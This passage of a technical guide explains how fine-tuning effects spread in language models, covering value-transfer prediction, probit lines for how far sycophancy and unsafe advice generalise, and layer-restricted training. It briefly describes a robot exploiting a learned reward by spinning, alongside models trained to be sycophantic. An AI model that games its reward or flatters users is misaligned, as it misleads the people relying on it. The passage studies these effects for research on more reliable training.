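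The typical model was 89% accurate on new questions of the same kind, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on questions that mixed the two groups of cities. Neither accuracy on the familiar questions nor the loss in the original training reliably predicted which models would do well on the mixed ones. Accuracy varied much less when only the fine-tuning seed changed, except in models near the borderline. A designer who fine-tunes one existing model several times therefore measures only part of the variation, and the result may not hold for another model, even one with the same architecture and training data.

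Fine-tuning is expensive, so few researchers compare several seeds, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). That paper uses three seeds and reports both the average score and the direction that most of the fine-tuned copies share. The average alone can mislead. If three copies choose the American product 18, 2 and 2 times out of 20, the average of about 7 suggests a weak preference for cheap products, but one copy strongly prefers American products and the other two strongly prefer cheap ones.

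### Predicting which values change together

A designer can't test every value, so it would help to predict which ones a data set is likely to affect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as acknowledging uncertainty and respecting a user's choices. They trained four models on one value at a time, either with 4,000 preference pairs and Direct Preference Optimization or with 5,000 demonstrations. They could use both methods for 49 of the values, and they measured the effect of each training run on all 66.

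To measure the effects, they generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener wants a clear yes or no about pruning roses before a frost, although the published advice is contradictory. A confident answer gives the gardener what they asked for, but at the expense of a value such as acknowledging uncertainty. A language model scored how far each response followed a given value, and Liu and colleagues averaged the scores. If a is the original model's average for value v₂, and a′ is the average after training on value v₁, the transfer from v₁ to v₂ is

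$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the possible improvement, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.4 to 0.3 gives −0.25. In one model, training with preference pairs raised the intended value by an average of 0.33 and moved the other values up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half as much.

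Liu and colleagues tried to predict G without training on the values. For each value, they had the original model write answers that supported it and answers that opposed it, then calculated the average difference in the network's internal activity between the two kinds. The more similar these differences were for two values, the more training on one tended to strengthen the other. The best methods based on internal activity had a rank correlation with G of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions. Such methods could reach at most about 0.89, because they give a pair of values the same score in both directions, while training on the first can strengthen the second more or less than the reverse.

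Some of the transfer may come from ambiguous data. Many of the original preference pairs favoured several values at once, but Liu and colleagues assigned each pair to just one. The pairs used to train a model on "acknowledging uncertainty" could therefore also have given it evidence for another value that predicted the same choices.

The low correlation for descriptions suggests that wording is an unreliable basis for estimating sizes and priors. Two explanations can sound alike but lead a model to behave differently, or sound unrelated but change together. A designer who merges explanations because they are worded similarly, or sets each one's prior by counting its words, may be working with a list that doesn't match the distinctions the model makes. Example answers are a safer basis for both estimates, although Liu and colleagues did not test this directly. Comparing the text of the supporting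 and opposing answers predicted transfer much better than comparing the descriptions did, even with the same measure of similarity.

A capable model can get more information from descriptions. When Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the definitions of their tests, its forecasts of the effects of fine-tuning on demonstrations correlated with the results at up to 0.35. Experiments gave better predictions of the side effects of training a model on a trait. Instructing the model to show the trait predicted them with a correlation of 0.58, and the results of the same training on other models predicted them with a correlation of 0.71.

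However, the training method has to match. Across Liu and colleagues' four models, patterns of transfer correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 when the method was the same, and at 0.58 to 0.69 when one model had learned from preference pairs and the other from demonstrations. A designer also can't assume that an effect works in reverse. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments with demonstrations, the effect of trait A on trait B correlated only weakly with the effect of B on A (0.18).

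### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Another kind of forecast concerns the same behaviour in different fields. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and on sycophantic answers about law or medicine that agreed with whatever the user believed. They varied settings such as the learning rate, so that some models barely learned the behaviour and others almost always showed it. They then compared how often the behaviour appeared in the training field and in other fields.

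The two rates lie close to a straight line after a *probit* transform, written Φ⁻¹. This converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here p_in is the rate in the training field and p_out is the rate in another field. The slope β measures how strongly p_out varies with p_in. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time should give unsafe advice in the other field 31% of the time. If the medical rate is 98%, the rate in the other field should be 77%.

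Each pair of fields has its own line, but that line was surprisingly similar across the five models. A single line from medicine to do-it-yourself advice accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformed rates. The fit is close partly because the settings varied widely, and almost any rising relationship looks strong when models range from having learned nothing to having learned everything.

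As a stricter test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. In the typical case, the line accounted for 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy, and the predicted rates were off by about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than always guessing the new model's average would have. They used the same seed for every training run, so the errors don't include variation between seeds.

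### Why regularisation moves a model along the line

*Regularisation* means limiting how much training can change a model. Mukherjee and colleagues tried two common forms. *Weight decay* pulls the weights towards zero, and *low-rank adaptation* allows only a restricted kind of change to each layer. Neither method changed the slope by more than 0.13 in the model the team examined most closely. The methods reduced unsafe advice in other fields mainly by reducing it in the training field as well.

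There is a possible reason in the small model with one weight for "cheap" and another for "cheap cheese". When cheapness was a strong feature, cheap beans gained 0.9 times as much as cheap cheese. A penalty on the size of the weight changes shrinks both gains by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 0.9.

To change the ratio, the designer has to change which weights can move. If training could adjust only the weight for "cheap cheese", the beans' score would stay the same. Mukherjee and colleagues did something loosely similar by training only three consecutive layers of each network. For unsafe advice, the slope was generally lower when those layers were closer to the end of the network. The slope from medicine to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. In the model they examined most closely, slopes were typically 0.28 lower when they trained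 only the last three layers than when they trained the whole network.

A lower slope mainly helps once the model has learned the behaviour well. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models that had different layers trained but nearly the same rate of unsafe advice in the training field. When that rate was at least 50%, training the last layers instead of the first typically reduced unsafe advice in other fields by 28 percentage points. Across all rates, the typical reduction was only 2 points.

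Nobody has established why the later layers behave differently. They may contain fewer features that other fields share, but another experiment doesn't support a simple version of this idea. When Mukherjee and colleagues added a pattern of activity typical of unsafe answers to one layer at a time, the effect was largest in the middle layers rather than falling steadily with depth.

The method did not work for sycophancy, which spread almost completely whichever layers were trained. Training only the later layers also lowered the slope when a model learned to answer reading-comprehension questions, so it can restrict useful learning. A designer who wants a model to learn general thrift from choices about cheese would be better off with a steep slope.

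### What each forecast requires

The table compares the methods. The correlations come from different traits and tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | What it forecasts | What it needs | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of descriptions | Which values change together | The descriptions | 0.05 |
| Forecast by a language model | Which traits change, and in which direction | Definitions of the traits and tests | Up to 0.35 |
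| Similarity of internal activity | Which values change together | Answers for and against each value, and access to the network | 0.45 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait | Which traits change, and roughly how much | A test for every trait | 0.58 |
| The same training on other models | Which traits change, and roughly how much | A full training run for each trait | 0.71 |
| Probit line | The rate of a behaviour in another field | Earlier models tested in both fields, and the new model's rate in the training field | Typical error of 10 points |

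All the methods except the probit line can be used before the new model is trained. Until then, the line gives only conditional predictions, such as how often unsafe advice would appear elsewhere if the rate in medicine reached 80%. Its calibration also depends on how the answers are judged. Mukherjee and colleagues' usual judge rated 25.4% of the medical and do-it-yourself answers as unsafe, but only 4.3% of the same answers met a stricter definition of misalignment.

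The line doesn't show which explanation a model has learned within the training field, so a designer using preference data should measure the rate within that field on conflict pairs. The line may also need to be rechecked for preference data, because Mukherjee and colleagues trained on demonstrations, not comparisons.

### Warning signs and remedies

Another useful check for a reward model is to see whether it scores bad results higher than good ones. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the learned reward gave an average score of 45.0 to a robot that folded its arm and spun, and 3.4 to one trained on the true reward. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the recorded attempts, so the error appeared only after a robot had trained to maximise the score.

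| Warning sign | Probable cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High score on ambiguous pairs, low score on conflict pairs in the training field | The model learned a feature that accompanied the value | Add conflict pairs and increase their share of the data |
| Good choices in the training field, no change elsewhere | The learned scope is too narrow | Add choices from several other fields, or documents that explain the reason |
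| An unwanted behaviour appears in other fields | The learned scope is too wide | Add counterexamples, inoculate, or train only the later layers |
| The control model changes just as much | Fine-tuning itself caused the change | Discount the change, and revise the data if the intended value hasn't moved |
| Copies with different seeds follow different explanations | The data don't settle the question | Add pairs on which those explanations disagree |
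| Behaviour changes when a prompt resembles the training prompts | The model tied the behaviour to the prompt | Vary the instructions and wording in training |
| The reward model scores bad results above good ones | It relies on a misleading feature | Add comparisons between those results and good ones |
| "None of these" has the highest score | The right explanation is missing from the list | Study the unexpected choices and write new candidates |

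After any of these changes, the designer needs new test pairs, because the old ones have influenced the data. The designer also needs new pairs after using the old ones to choose the best of several copies. A copy with no preference will pick the intended product in at least 15 of 20 conflict pairs about 2% of the time, so with ten such copies, the chance that at least one does so is 19%.
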